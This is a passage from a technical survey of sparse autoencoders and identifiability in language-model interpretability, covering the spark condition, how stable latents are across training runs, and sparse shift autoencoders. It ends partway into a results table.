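Let the columns of a matrix D be the writing directions of m factors in a space of n dimensions. The embedding is h = Dz, where z is the list of factor values, or code. When m is greater than n, some nonzero vector v satisfies Dv = 0, so the codes z and z + v give the same embedding, and no method that receives only h can tell them apart. For the three directions at 120 degrees in the earlier examples, v can be (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so the codes (1, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) give the same embedding.

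Of all the codes that fit this embedding, (1, 0, 0) is the only one with a single nonzero value. If only one factor is ever active at a time, the embedding therefore determines the code. The same reasoning works when up to k factors are active. If two codes each have at most k nonzero values and give the same embedding, their difference has at most 2k nonzero values, and D maps it to zero. If every set of 2k columns of D is linearly independent, the difference must be zero, so the two codes are equal.

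This uniqueness requirement is the spark condition, which Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, take from the older mathematics of dictionary learning. A set of linearly independent vectors in n dimensions can have at most n members, so the condition requires 2k ≤ n. In 768 dimensions, at most 384 factors can be active at once, but the total number of factors can be far larger.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

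In practice both the dictionary and the codes are unknown, and an SAE learns them together. It has an encoder, which computes the code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the embedding:

z = σ(W_enc(h − b) + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b.

Each row of W_enc is the reading direction of one latent, and each column of W_dec is that latent's dictionary vector, which serves as its writing direction. The vector b centres the data, b_enc sets a separate threshold for each latent, and σ is a function that turns most values into zeros. Training minimises the average over many embeddings of

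‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·S(z),

where S(z) is a penalty on codes that are not sparse and λ is its weight.

The ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and uses the sum of the values in z as the penalty. Halving every value in z and doubling every dictionary vector would lower this penalty without changing the reconstruction, so designers fix the length of the dictionary vectors at 1. The penalty also makes the values too small. If an embedding is x times a single dictionary vector, the loss for the value z is (x − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = x − λ/2 instead of z = x.

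The TopK version avoids this bias. Its σ keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty, but it uses the same number of latents for simple and complicated inputs. Many latents in such an SAE can stop activating on any input. To revive them, designers add a small loss that trains inactive latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed. JumpReLU, another variant, gives each latent its own learned threshold and sets any value below it to zero.

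SAEs can be large even for small language models. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on the 512-dimensional embeddings of Pythia-70M, using up to a billion tokens and keeping 64, 128 or 256 latents active.

### When the sparsest description is the wrong one

Suppose two factors have the writing directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1), and the dictionary also contains d₃ = (1, 1)/√2. An input with both factors at value 1 has the embedding (1, 1), which equals both d₁ + d₂ and √2·d₃, so the reconstruction error is zero for either description. The correct description has two active latents and a penalty of 2λ, while the description with d₃ has one active latent and a penalty of 1.41λ, so the incorrect description has the lower loss. In a TopK SAE, using d₃ frees a latent that can reduce the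 error elsewhere in the embedding.

Training also favors adding d₃ to the dictionary, even when the factors are uncorrelated. If each factor is present in half of all inputs, independently of the other, a dictionary of d₁ and d₂ has one active latent per input on average, and adding d₃ reduces this to 0.75. Once the SAE has learned d₃, the d₁ latent is active only when the second factor is absent, so it no longer tracks the first factor. Raising the d₃ latent by 1 moves each factor by 0.71.

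Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate the same effect with coloured shapes. Three colours and three shapes need six latents, two of them active for each object. An SAE with nine latents can instead give each combination, such as "blue square", its own latent, so that only one is active for each object. They define canonical units as a set of latents that is unique, complete (it includes every factor) and atomic (no latent splits into simpler ones). They tested completeness and atomicity in separate experiments.

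SAE stitching tests completeness by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. The test used eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. If the smaller SAE already represents a latent's information, adding the latent counts that information twice and makes the reconstruction worse. If the information is new, the reconstruction improves. Latents tended to improve the reconstruction when their dictionary vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every dictionary vector in the smaller SAE. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and on inputs with this phrase the smaller SAE's error rose about twice as much as the larger one's.

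Small SAEs therefore miss factors, but larger ones do not just add the missing factors. Some latents in the larger SAEs were similar to several latents in a smaller SAE, as d₃ is to d₁ and d₂. To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the dictionary vectors of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, of which about four were active for each dictionary vector. It decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that begin with a capital E. Given the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model chose the right latent out of five 73% of the time, where chance is 20%.

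This is good evidence that large dictionaries contain combinations, but weaker evidence that any particular latent is only a combination, since the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the dictionary vectors. Einstein could also be a separate factor whose writing direction happens to lie close to those of related factors. The remaining 45% would then include whatever is specific to Einstein. The experiments do show that dictionary size changes which units appear, and neither the loss nor the data identifies a correct size.

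### Differences between training runs

Changing only the random seed also changes the latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on a layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximise average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the dictionary vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents, while SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

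Even with nine SAEs trained from different seeds, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret. For example, the description of a latent for abbreviated places and institutions in legal citations scored 0.85 out of 1 for accuracy, but the latent's nearest partner in the other run responded to punctuation. A single SAE can therefore miss properties that another run on the same data picks up.

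Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They adapt the mean correlation coefficient to dictionaries by pairing the dictionary vectors of two runs and averaging the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs. TopK SAEs on language-model embeddings reached 0.80 on this score. They conclude that SAEs can be consistent with the right architecture and training, and they want consistency between runs to become a standard test.

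The two findings conflict less than they appear to. If 70% of the latents match with a similarity of 0.97 and the other 30% with a similarity of 0.4, the average is 0.80, even though nearly a third of the dictionary does not recur. Paulo and Belrose observed two such groups in their data. Their count of matching latents also requires the encoder vectors to match, and it falls as the dictionary grows, so results for different SAE sizes are not directly comparable.

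Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often latents recur across training runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, they trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a dictionary vector with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. The average latent recurred in about 75% of them, but about 52% of the latents recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%.

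Latents that rarely recur (unstable latents) matter less to the reconstruction than those that nearly always recur (stable latents). Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but this still harmed the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much less than removing the stable ones. Descriptions of unstable latents more often mentioned fragments of words (39% against 11%), while those of stable latents more often concerned phrases and broader meanings.

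The design of the SAE matters too, as the same study found on GPT-2:

| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Nearly always recur | Almost never recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The ReLU version is the most stable but reconstructs the embeddings least well. In TopK SAEs, allowing more active latents improves reconstruction but makes the latents less stable, and Paulo and Belrose report the same pattern. Longer training improves stability, but the fraction of latents that almost never recur levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

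Lim and colleagues found a much sharper drop on Pythia-70M. With 64 active latents, 64% of latents recurred in all three of their runs. The share fell to 56% with 128 active latents and to 3% with 256. The embeddings have 512 dimensions, so 256 is the largest k that the spark condition allows. But the limit may not have caused the drop, because only 21% of the latents in those SAEs were active often enough to study, which suggests that training had gone wrong in other ways.

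Their main result is that one run is enough to predict which latents will recur. A simple classifier using six statistics from a single SAE ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one 87% of the time. The best single statistic, how close a latent's dictionary vector is to its ten nearest neighbours, reached 82%, while how often the latent is active reached only 61%. Latents in crowded regions recurred more often than isolated ones, which the researchers had expected to be the most reliable.

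Most recurring latents respond to the same inputs in each run. Similar directions alone would not show this, because a crowded latent is bound to have some vector nearby in another dictionary, so Lim and colleagues compared when the latents were active. With 64 active latents, the values of matched stable latents had a median correlation of 0.90 across runs, while those of the second-best match had a correlation close to zero.

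### Unstable latents in stable subspaces

A latent that appears in only one SAE may still describe something real. Suppose a language model represents the days of the week as a circle. One SAE might cover the circle with latents centred on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and another with latents centred on Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday. None of the latents match, but both sets span the same plane.

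Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial 32-dimensional embeddings generated from 100 factors, with eight active at a time. Eighty factors had unrelated writing directions, and the other 20 had directions in a single plane. SAEs from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. The spark condition predicts this failure because any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent. On average, 1.6 of these 20 factors were active at once, so many embeddings had several equally sparse descriptions.

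In GPT-2, the dictionary vectors of unstable latents had an effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions they fill) of 59–65% of the embedding's dimensions, compared with 80–81% for stable latents. The main directions of the unstable set in one SAE also accounted well for the unstable sets in others. This supports the idea that runs choose different axes within a common region, but that region fills about 460 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, whereas in the artificial data it was a plane. The difference in rank may also partly reflect the smaller number of unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues claim that this mechanism can produce instability, not that it explains every unstable latent.

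They also built a more stable SAE by pooling the latents of several runs, removing near-duplicates and initializing a new SAE with the latents that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. The method improves agreement between runs, but because it selects the most common latents, it also keeps any combined latent, such as d₃, that training reliably produces.

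### Conditions for recovering the factors

Several theoretical results show that an SAE should find the factors, each under different conditions. In the uniqueness theorem that Song and colleagues use, there is a finite set of codes, each with k nonzero values, such that any two dictionaries that satisfy the spark condition and exactly describe the resulting embeddings are equal, up to order and scale. They argue that a well-trained TopK SAE comes close to meeting these conditions. In a test with 16 factors in eight dimensions and three factors active at a time, TopK SAEs recovered the true dictionary with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU SAEs.

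In that test, the SAE had the correct number of latents and the correct k. The theorem also guarantees uniqueness only for a very large set of codes, whose size is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k latents. For three active latents out of 16, this is 940,800, more than the 50,000 samples in the test. For an SAE with 4,096 latents and 40 active, it is more than 10¹⁹⁴. Fewer samples may well be enough, as they were in the test, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Language-model SAEs also never reconstruct their embeddings exactly.

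Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the best possible solution of a simple SAE, without bias terms, whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder. If the factors' writing directions form a regular polygon or opposite pairs, the loss is lowest when the dictionary consists of exactly these directions. The encoder can still return the wrong values. Take three directions at 120 degrees and factor values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The dot products of the embedding with the three directions are

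- 0.7 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.3,
- 0.5 − 0.35 − 0.15 = 0,
- 0.3 − 0.35 − 0.25 = −0.3,

so the SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0), and two of the three factors vanish.

The example combines two separate problems. The values (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) are 0.3·(1, 1, 1) plus (0.4, 0.2, 0), and the (1, 1, 1) part cancels in the embedding, so no method could recover it. The remaining values, (0.4, 0.2, 0), describe the embedding exactly, but the SAE doesn't recover them either. The encoder estimates each factor with a single dot product, and interference from the first factor hides the second. The dictionary is already correct, so improving it cannot fix this error.

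Cui and colleagues prove that both problems disappear when factors are extremely rare. Almost every embedding then contains at most one active factor, which the encoder recovers exactly. If there are also as many latents as factors, the correct solution is unique. Embeddings in language models are unlikely to be that sparse, since SAEs usually need dozens of active latents to describe them. For less sparse factors, Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight to reconstruction error on embedding coordinates that mix more factors.

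These results concern the minimum of the loss, which training may not reach. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove a guarantee for a training procedure. In their model, each embedding is a sum of a few factors' writing directions, weighted by nonnegative values. In their example, a language model predicts the word "burglary" from an embedding that combines "muddy footprint" with "broken window". Chen and colleagues require nonnegative values because, they argue, the opposite of a factor usually means something different.

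Bias adaptation adjusts each latent's threshold during training, raising it if the latent is active too often and lowering it if the latent is almost never active. The aim is for each latent to respond only when its own factor is present. The paper proves that this procedure recovers every factor if the data follow its assumed model and meet further conditions. For language models, it uses a practical variant that gives groups of latents different target activation frequencies, because real factors are not equally common. On models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, this variant produced more consistent latents than TopK and matched the best trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. The proof does not cover the variant on real embeddings, whose true factors are unknown.

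### A stable dictionary does not imply stable codes

Most studies of consistency compare dictionaries, but a user who reads or edits an embedding works with the codes. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that two SAEs can have the same dictionary and the same reconstruction error, yet assign different codes to the same inputs. Their construction places four dictionary vectors in one plane. For example, let these be

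(1, 0), (0, 1), (0.894, 0.447) and (0.447, 0.894).

The embedding (1, 1) is the sum of the first pair, with code (1, 1, 0, 0). It is also 0.745 times the sum of the second pair, with code (0, 0, 0.745, 0.745). Both codes have two active latents and no error, so a sparsity limit of two allows either, and different encoders could use different codes.

The theorem proves that such dictionaries exist, but the one in the proof is artificial because all of its vectors lie in a k-dimensional space. It does not show that trained SAEs have this problem, so the claim in the paper's abstract that SAEs are likely to differ between runs rests on the experiments, which do show the problem. Two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, with 4,096 latents and 40 active, had an average dictionary similarity of 0.81. After matching the latents, the overlap between the active sets (the number of latents active in both SAEs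 divided by the number active in either) was 0.40, so the SAEs shared only about 23 of their 40 active latents.

#### The approximate restricted isometry condition

To rule out such ambiguity, one can require that the dictionary roughly preserve the length of a code:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²,

for a constant δ less than 1. If two codes z and z′ reconstruct the same embedding with errors of at most ε, then D(z − z′) has a length of at most 2ε. The lower bound applied to z − z′ gives

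‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε / √(1 − δ).

The codes must therefore be close when the error is small, and equal when it is zero. The four vectors in the plane fail the condition because D maps the nonzero difference between the two codes above to zero.

The classical version, the restricted isometry property, requires this for every possible combination of latents, which is far too many to check. Nelson and colleagues define an approximate restricted isometry property, which requires it only for combinations that occur in the data. For each pair of observed codes, the condition must hold for all codes that use only latents active in at least one of the two. This property can be estimated from a trained SAE, but it gives no guarantee for inputs of a different kind.

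Their main theorem states that two SAEs that satisfy the condition, and whose reconstruction errors are small enough, have nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, up to order and sign. The theorem also makes two assumptions about the data. The first is that each latent sometimes occurs in two inputs that share no other active latent, because two latents that always appear together cannot be told apart. The second is that, for each set of active latents, the values vary in all directions. After the paper's acceptance, the researchers checked the proof with the Lean proof assistant, found the original version of this second assumption too weak, and replaced it.

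The theorem requires a reconstruction error far below what SAEs achieve. With 40 active latents, the bound in the proof allows an error of less than 1% of the length of the longest embedding. The SAEs trained on Pythia-160M had errors of about 40%. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that any of the trained SAEs are stable, but it does identify properties worth improving.

#### The modified SAE and its results

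Nelson and colleagues change the TopK SAE in three ways:

1. **Negative values.** The SAE keeps the k values largest in magnitude, whether positive or negative. A standard SAE needs two latents for a direction and its opposite, which wastes half of the dictionary and breaks the length condition.
2. **A penalty on the dictionary.** Training penalises sets of latents that violate the length condition. For each input it checks the 2k latents with the largest values before the cut, since these are the most likely to interfere with one another.
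3. **A multi-step encoder.** The encoder repeats its calculation five times, and each time it takes into account what the current code already explains.

The multi-step encoder corrects errors like the one in the example with three directions at 120 degrees, where one step gave (0.3, 0, 0) instead of the exact code (0.4, 0.2, 0). The second step subtracts the embedding that this code produces. The remainder's dot product with the second direction is 0.15, and adding this to the second coordinate gives (0.3, 0.15, 0). Further steps approach the exact code.

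The changes were tested on artificial embeddings with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, and on Pythia-160M. Each row below adds one change to the row above it. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between matched dictionary vectors from two runs, and overlap is the measure of shared active latents described above.

| SAE | Similarity, artificial | Overlap, artificial | Similarity, Pythia | Overlap, Pythia | Squared error, Pythia |
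|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| With negative values | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| With dictionary penalty | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| With multi-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

On the artificial data, the full model was almost perfectly stable. Part of the gain came from how the data were made, since factor values could be negative and a standard TopK SAE cannot represent such values with one latent per factor. On Pythia, most of the improvement came from allowing negative values. The dictionary penalty reduced the overlap from 0.63 to 0.53, still above the original 0.40. The multi-step encoder gave the best reconstruction but the least stable codes. On embeddings from the image network DINOv2, the version with the penalty had the highest overlap, 0.59 compared with 0.52 for TopK.

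The penalty brought the Pythia dictionaries closer to the length condition, as intended. Codes computed from a fixed dictionary by a slower algorithm also agreed better between runs, with the overlap rising from 0.40 to 0.47, but the trained encoder did not benefit. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining instability is an optimisation problem, which would explain why a more capable encoder reconstructs better without becoming more consistent.

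Stability also did not make the latents clearly more useful. In standard SAE tests on Pythia-160M, all four versions identified labelled properties about equally well, with accuracies between 0.906 and 0.909. The plain TopK SAE was best at removing a misleading property from a classifier by setting latents to zero. This comparison may favour TopK, because zeroing a latent may be a less natural way to remove a property when the latent can be negative.

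### Stability and the true factors

Agreement between runs is evidence only of statistical identifiability. In the example with d₁, d₂ and d₃, runs will agree perfectly if every embedding is a multiple of d₁, d₂ or d₁ + d₂, with varying strength, and the TopK SAE has three latents and k = 1. Only a dictionary with the directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ can then reconstruct all the embeddings exactly, so every successful run will return it, with the same codes. The length condition holds, with δ = 0.71, so the uniqueness theorem of Nelson and colleagues applies. Yet the data came from two factors, and the third latent changes both. A process with three factors that never occur together would have produced the same embeddings, and for that process the SAE's dictionary would be correct.

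Song and colleagues found that agreement between runs closely followed agreement with the true factors, but in their main comparison the SAE had the right number of latents and the right k. Neither number is known for a language model. Leask and colleagues' results suggest that SAEs of different sizes learn different features, so agreement between runs at one size does not show that the size is correct.

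Stability across seeds is still a useful check on whether a latent reflects something the network has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. Automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well, but few latents recurred between seeds. A plausible description is therefore poor evidence of learning, and recurrence is better evidence.

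A latent's low stability is a reason to be careful about using it alone to change one property, though the group of latents around it may still span a reproducible subspace. Even a stable latent may combine several factors. Checking for this requires inputs in which one factor changes while the others stay the same, which is why some newer SAEs train on the differences between embeddings instead of the embeddings themselves.

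## Fixing the axes with paired, labelled or interventional data

The most direct way to find a factor's writing direction is to compare two inputs that differ only in that factor. In the running example, changing only a sentence's tense shifts its embedding by a multiple of b. But someone has to choose the factor in advance and write matching texts, and rewording a sentence usually changes something else. Under certain conditions, the axes can also be fixed using data that is easier to collect, without identifying which factors changed.

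The impossibility theorem does not apply to paired, labelled or interventional data because it concerns only separate observations from a single distribution. Alternative coordinates that reproduce every observation may still fail to reproduce how observations differ between groups or within pairs.

### Domain labels

An auxiliary variable is something known about each input that affects how the factors are distributed, such as the website a text came from. Khemakhem, Kingma, Monti and Hyvärinen used one in their 2020 identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE). They assume the factors are independent within each domain (each value of the auxiliary variable), and their distributions belong to a known family and change between domains. The map g from factors to observations may be nonlinear, but different factor values must give different observations.

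Suppose there are two Gaussian factors with mean 0 and three domains. The variances of z₁ and z₂ are 1 and 1 in domain 0, 4 and 1 in domain 1, and 1 and 4 in domain 2. The density of an observation x is the density of its factors times a term that accounts for how much g stretches space at that point. This term is the same in every domain, so it cancels when one domain's density is divided by another's:

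log p₁(x)/p₀(x) = ⅜·z₁² − log 2.

The data therefore determine z₁² for every observation, even though g is unknown. A rival model of the same kind, with factors w₁ and w₂, must reproduce this ratio, so z₁² = αw₁² + βw₂² + c for some constants α, β and c. The points with z₁ = 0 form a single unbounded curve. If α and β are both nonzero, the points with αw₁² + βw₂² + c = 0 form an ellipse, a hyperbola, two crossing lines, a single point or nothing. So α or β must be zero, and z₁ is a multiple of a single rival coordinate. Domain 2 gives the same result for z₂.

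Domains that differ only in the means of the factors are not enough to fix the axes. If z₁ is Gaussian with unit variance and only its mean moves, from 0 to m, the log ratio is m·z₁ − m²/2. Ratios of this kind determine the factors only up to a linear map, and if the factors are Gaussian with equal variances, a rotation of them still fits the data.

With one changing statistic per factor, as here, iVAE also needs at least one more domain than there are factors, so a language model with thousands of factors would need thousands of domains. Independence within domains is also doubtful for text, since the reviews on one website may still use the past tense mainly for good experiences.

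### Data filtered on one factor

Sometimes a person can recognise a factor but cannot vary it. Rajendran and colleagues studied this case in 2024 using concept-conditional data sets, each selected for the value of one factor, such as only positive texts.

In the running example, selection by sentiment depends only on s, so the density of embeddings among the selected texts, divided by their density in the whole collection, is a function of s. Since s = u·h, this ratio is constant along lines perpendicular to u, which determines the reading direction u up to scale. This works even if sentiment and tense are correlated, whereas the difference between group means would then contain some of b.

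The writing direction a must also be perpendicular to v, the reading direction for tense, so u alone does not determine it. The user therefore needs a second collection filtered by tense, and in general one for every factor that could interfere. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* describes the guarantee of Rajendran and colleagues as recovering the subspaces that contain the concepts, up to a linear map. Steering one concept would then require further pairs that differ only in that concept.

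### Pairs that share some unknown factors

Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, use unlabelled pairs of images. The two images share the values of some factors, the remaining factors take new random values, and the learner is not told which factors are shared. For example, in two frames of a robot arm filmed moments apart, some joints have usually moved and others have not.

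Pairs that differ in exactly one factor rule out the rotated Gaussian from the impossibility argument. If the first factor changes from 1 to 2 while the second stays at 0, the rotated coordinates u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2 move from (0.71, −0.71) to (1.41, −1.41). Both coordinates change, so a model that used u₁ and u₂ as its factors and changed only one per pair could not produce this pair.

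The theorem of Locatello and colleagues makes four assumptions:

- the factors are independent and continuous, and all have the same distribution;
- the map from factors to images is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse;
- every pair changes the same known number k of factors;
- for each factor, two pairs drawn at random have some chance of sharing that factor and no other.

Any model that satisfies these assumptions and reproduces the distribution of pairs has one coordinate per factor, though the coordinates may be in any order and each may be a nonlinear transformation of its factor. If lighting and camera angle always changed together or stayed the same together, for example, the last assumption would fail and comparing pairs could not separate them.

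Since k is usually unknown, the practical method estimates it anew for each pair. It is a variant of β-VAE, and training on a pair has three steps:

1. For each coordinate i, compute the divergence δᵢ between the encoder's Gaussians for the two images.
2. Set a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest δᵢ.
3. Treat the coordinates below the threshold as shared and replace their two Gaussians with an average, so that the pair has only one value for each of them. Then train as usual.

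With divergences of 0.1, 6.0, 0.3 and 4.1, the threshold is 3.05, so the method treats the first and third coordinates as shared. This rule can find the wrong k even if the encoder is already disentangled, contrary to what Locatello and colleagues claim, because a factor may change by only a small amount. For example, if two factors change and the divergences are 0, 6, 0 and 1, the threshold is 3 and the method wrongly treats the last coordinate as shared.

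"Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises" reports results from over 15,000 models trained on five image data sets, including one of real robot images. It reports that image pairs were enough to learn disentangled coordinates reliably, and that a user can choose between trained models without knowing the true factors. The unsupervised methods in the 2018 study had major problems with both. However, the image sets have only a few factors, and no factor outside the model's list can vary.

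### Singling out a factor that never changes alone

Neither the theorem on pairs nor the methods below need a pair that changes only one factor. Suppose that embeddings have three dimensions and three factors, with the writing directions

language ℓ = (1, 0, 0), tense t = (0.6, 0.8, 0), formality f = (0, 0.6, 0.8).

One group of pairs changes language and tense, another tense and formality, and a third language and formality, by amounts that vary from pair to pair. The differences between embeddings in the language-and-tense group are combinations of ℓ and t, so they fill the plane z = 0. Those in the tense-and-formality group fill the plane 16x − 12y + 9z = 0. The two planes meet in the line through the origin and (0.6, 0.8, 0), which is the writing direction for tense. The other two intersections give the directions for language and formality.

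In reinforcement learning, the agent's actions can supply these groups. The images before and after an action form a pair, and all pairs with the same action belong to one group. If one action moves a robot's shoulder and elbow, another its elbow and wrist, and a third its shoulder and wrist, any two actions have exactly one joint in common, so the intersections separate the joints. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea for factors that change over time and for actions that affect only a few of them.

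If a factor such as lighting changes between all images regardless of the action, every group of differences also contains the lighting direction. Two groups then intersect in a plane instead of a line, so the elbow's writing direction is known only up to an added multiple of the lighting direction.

### Sparse shift autoencoders

Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs) apply the intersection argument to language models without labels showing which pairs belong to which group. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues introduced them in 2025 in *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts*. A 2026 revision, retitled *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, runs its main tests on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M and uses Llama-3.1-8B to compare layers.

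An ordinary SAE has to represent every factor present in an embedding. An SSAE represents only what differs between two embeddings. For the phrases "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", three properties differ (the adjective, the colour and the texture) and two are the same (the shape and the object). If embeddings are linear in the factors, the shared properties cancel in the difference, which leaves

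δ = A_V c,

where c lists the changes in the factors, V is the set of factors that change in at least one pair, and the columns of A_V are their writing directions.

The encoder computes ĉ = W_e(δ − b_d) + b_e, and the decoder rebuilds the difference as W_d ĉ + b_d. Unlike an SAE, the encoder doesn't set negative values to zero, so one coordinate can represent both a change from English to French and the reverse. Training minimises the average squared reconstruction error subject to

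E‖ĉ‖₀ ≤ β,

where ‖ĉ‖₀ is the number of nonzero coordinates. Since this count has no useful gradient, the implementation limits the sum of absolute values instead. It also keeps the columns of W_d at length 1, as ReLU SAEs do.

The researchers limit sparsity with a fixed bound, β, instead of the penalty most SAEs use, because β then directly controls how sparse the coordinates are. The theory sets β to the average number of factors that change in a pair, which is unknown for real text. In practice, they train several runs at each setting and prefer settings whose runs agree. This selects for statistical identifiability, not structural identifiability.

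The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

1. **Linear encoding.** The embedding is a linear function of the factors.
2. **Independent writing directions.** The writing directions of the varying factors are linearly independent, so there can be no more varying factors than dimensions.
3. **Changes in every direction.** The changes in the data span all dimensions of the space of varying factors.
4. **Varied combinations.** For every factor, the pairs that leave it unchanged must, taken together, change all the others. For each combination of changing factors, the amounts must also follow a continuous distribution, so that they do not concentrate on a line or a few points.

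These conditions allow the factors to be correlated, and they allow up to all but one of the varying factors to change in a single pair. Unlike many classical results on dictionary learning, they do not require the writing directions to be nearly perpendicular.

### The proof in two stages

First consider training without the sparsity limit, with the two shift vectors set to zero. A perfect solution exists: the decoder uses A_V, and the encoder uses a matrix that undoes it, which exists because the columns of A_V are linearly independent. Every optimal solution must therefore have zero error. If R is its encoder matrix and Q its decoder matrix, QR A_V c = A_V c for every change c in the data. The changes span the whole space, so QR A_V = A_V. The square matrix M = R A_V must then be invertible, which gives

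ĉ = M c and Q = A_V M⁻¹.

The coordinates are thus correct up to an invertible linear map. This isn't enough for steering, because adding a column of Q to an embedding may change all the varying factors at once.

The sparsity limit removes the remaining freedom. The true coordinates have zero error and satisfy the limit, so any optimal solution must also have zero error and, on average, no more nonzero coordinates than the true solution. If one coordinate of ĉ mixes several factors, their changes almost never cancel, because the amounts vary continuously, so the coordinate is nonzero whenever any of those factors changes.

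Suppose the three groups of pairs described earlier are equally common. Every pair has two nonzero values in the true coordinates. If language + 0.5·tense replaces the language coordinate, pairs that change language and tense, or language and formality, still have two nonzero values. Pairs that change tense and formality have three, because the mixed coordinate is also nonzero. The average rises from 2 to 2.33, which exceeds the limit.

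In general, a solution can meet the limit only if the coordinate for language is zero in every pair that leaves language unchanged. By the fourth assumption, each of the other factors changes in at least one of those pairs, so the coordinate cannot depend on those factors. M can therefore only reorder and rescale the factors, and each column of Q is the writing direction of one factor, up to scale. To find out which factor a column changes, a user would still have to add it to an embedding, generate text and examine the result.

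### Where the assumptions may fail

Linear encoding is doubtful for some factors, such as the day of the week. The experiments mainly use the last layer because the theoretical case for linearity is strongest there.

Whether the number of varying factors stays within the limit depends on how the pairs are chosen. The paper suggests that users can pair any two texts at random, but random texts differ in almost everything, so nearly every factor in the collection would belong to V. The paper also says that a language model may encode billions of concepts, far more than its embeddings have dimensions. Taking differences solves the problem of too many factors only if the pairs hold most factors fixed, which takes some control over the data.

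The continuity assumption excludes yes-or-no factors. Suppose each pair in the three groups changes two of language (English to French), tense (present to past) and formality (informal to formal), always by one unit. Only three differences occur: ℓ + t, t + f and ℓ + f. An SSAE that uses these differences as its dictionary reconstructs every pair with one nonzero coordinate instead of two, so it meets the sparsity limit even though each coordinate changes two factors. If the direction of each change is random, this dictionary still needs only 1.5 nonzero coordinates on average. In real embeddings, the effect of switching to French will vary with the sentence, but this variation departs from the linear model and is not the kind the theorem requires.

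### Recovery experiments

The first tests used artificial data with known factors. Three, four or ten factors varied in the data, and up to two, three or seven of them, respectively, changed in a pair. In these three settings, SSAEs had mean correlation coefficients of 0.999, 0.999 and 0.993, compared with 0.873, 0.835 and 0.769 for an affine baseline. The artificial changes satisfied the continuity assumption, so these results confirm the theorem in the setting it describes.

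The language-model experiments use final-layer embeddings of paired words and texts, and compare the learned coordinates with labels. The language pairs are English and French names of household objects, and the gender pairs are words like "king" and "queen". Another set varies gender, language or both, and the correlated set varies language between English and French and between English and German. The last four sets use longer texts. The table shows MCC for the SSAE, a large SAE that other researchers had already trained on the same model, and a linear probe trained with labels.

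| Data | SSAE, Gemma | Public SAE, Gemma | Probe, Gemma | SSAE, Pythia | Public SAE, Pythia | Probe, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
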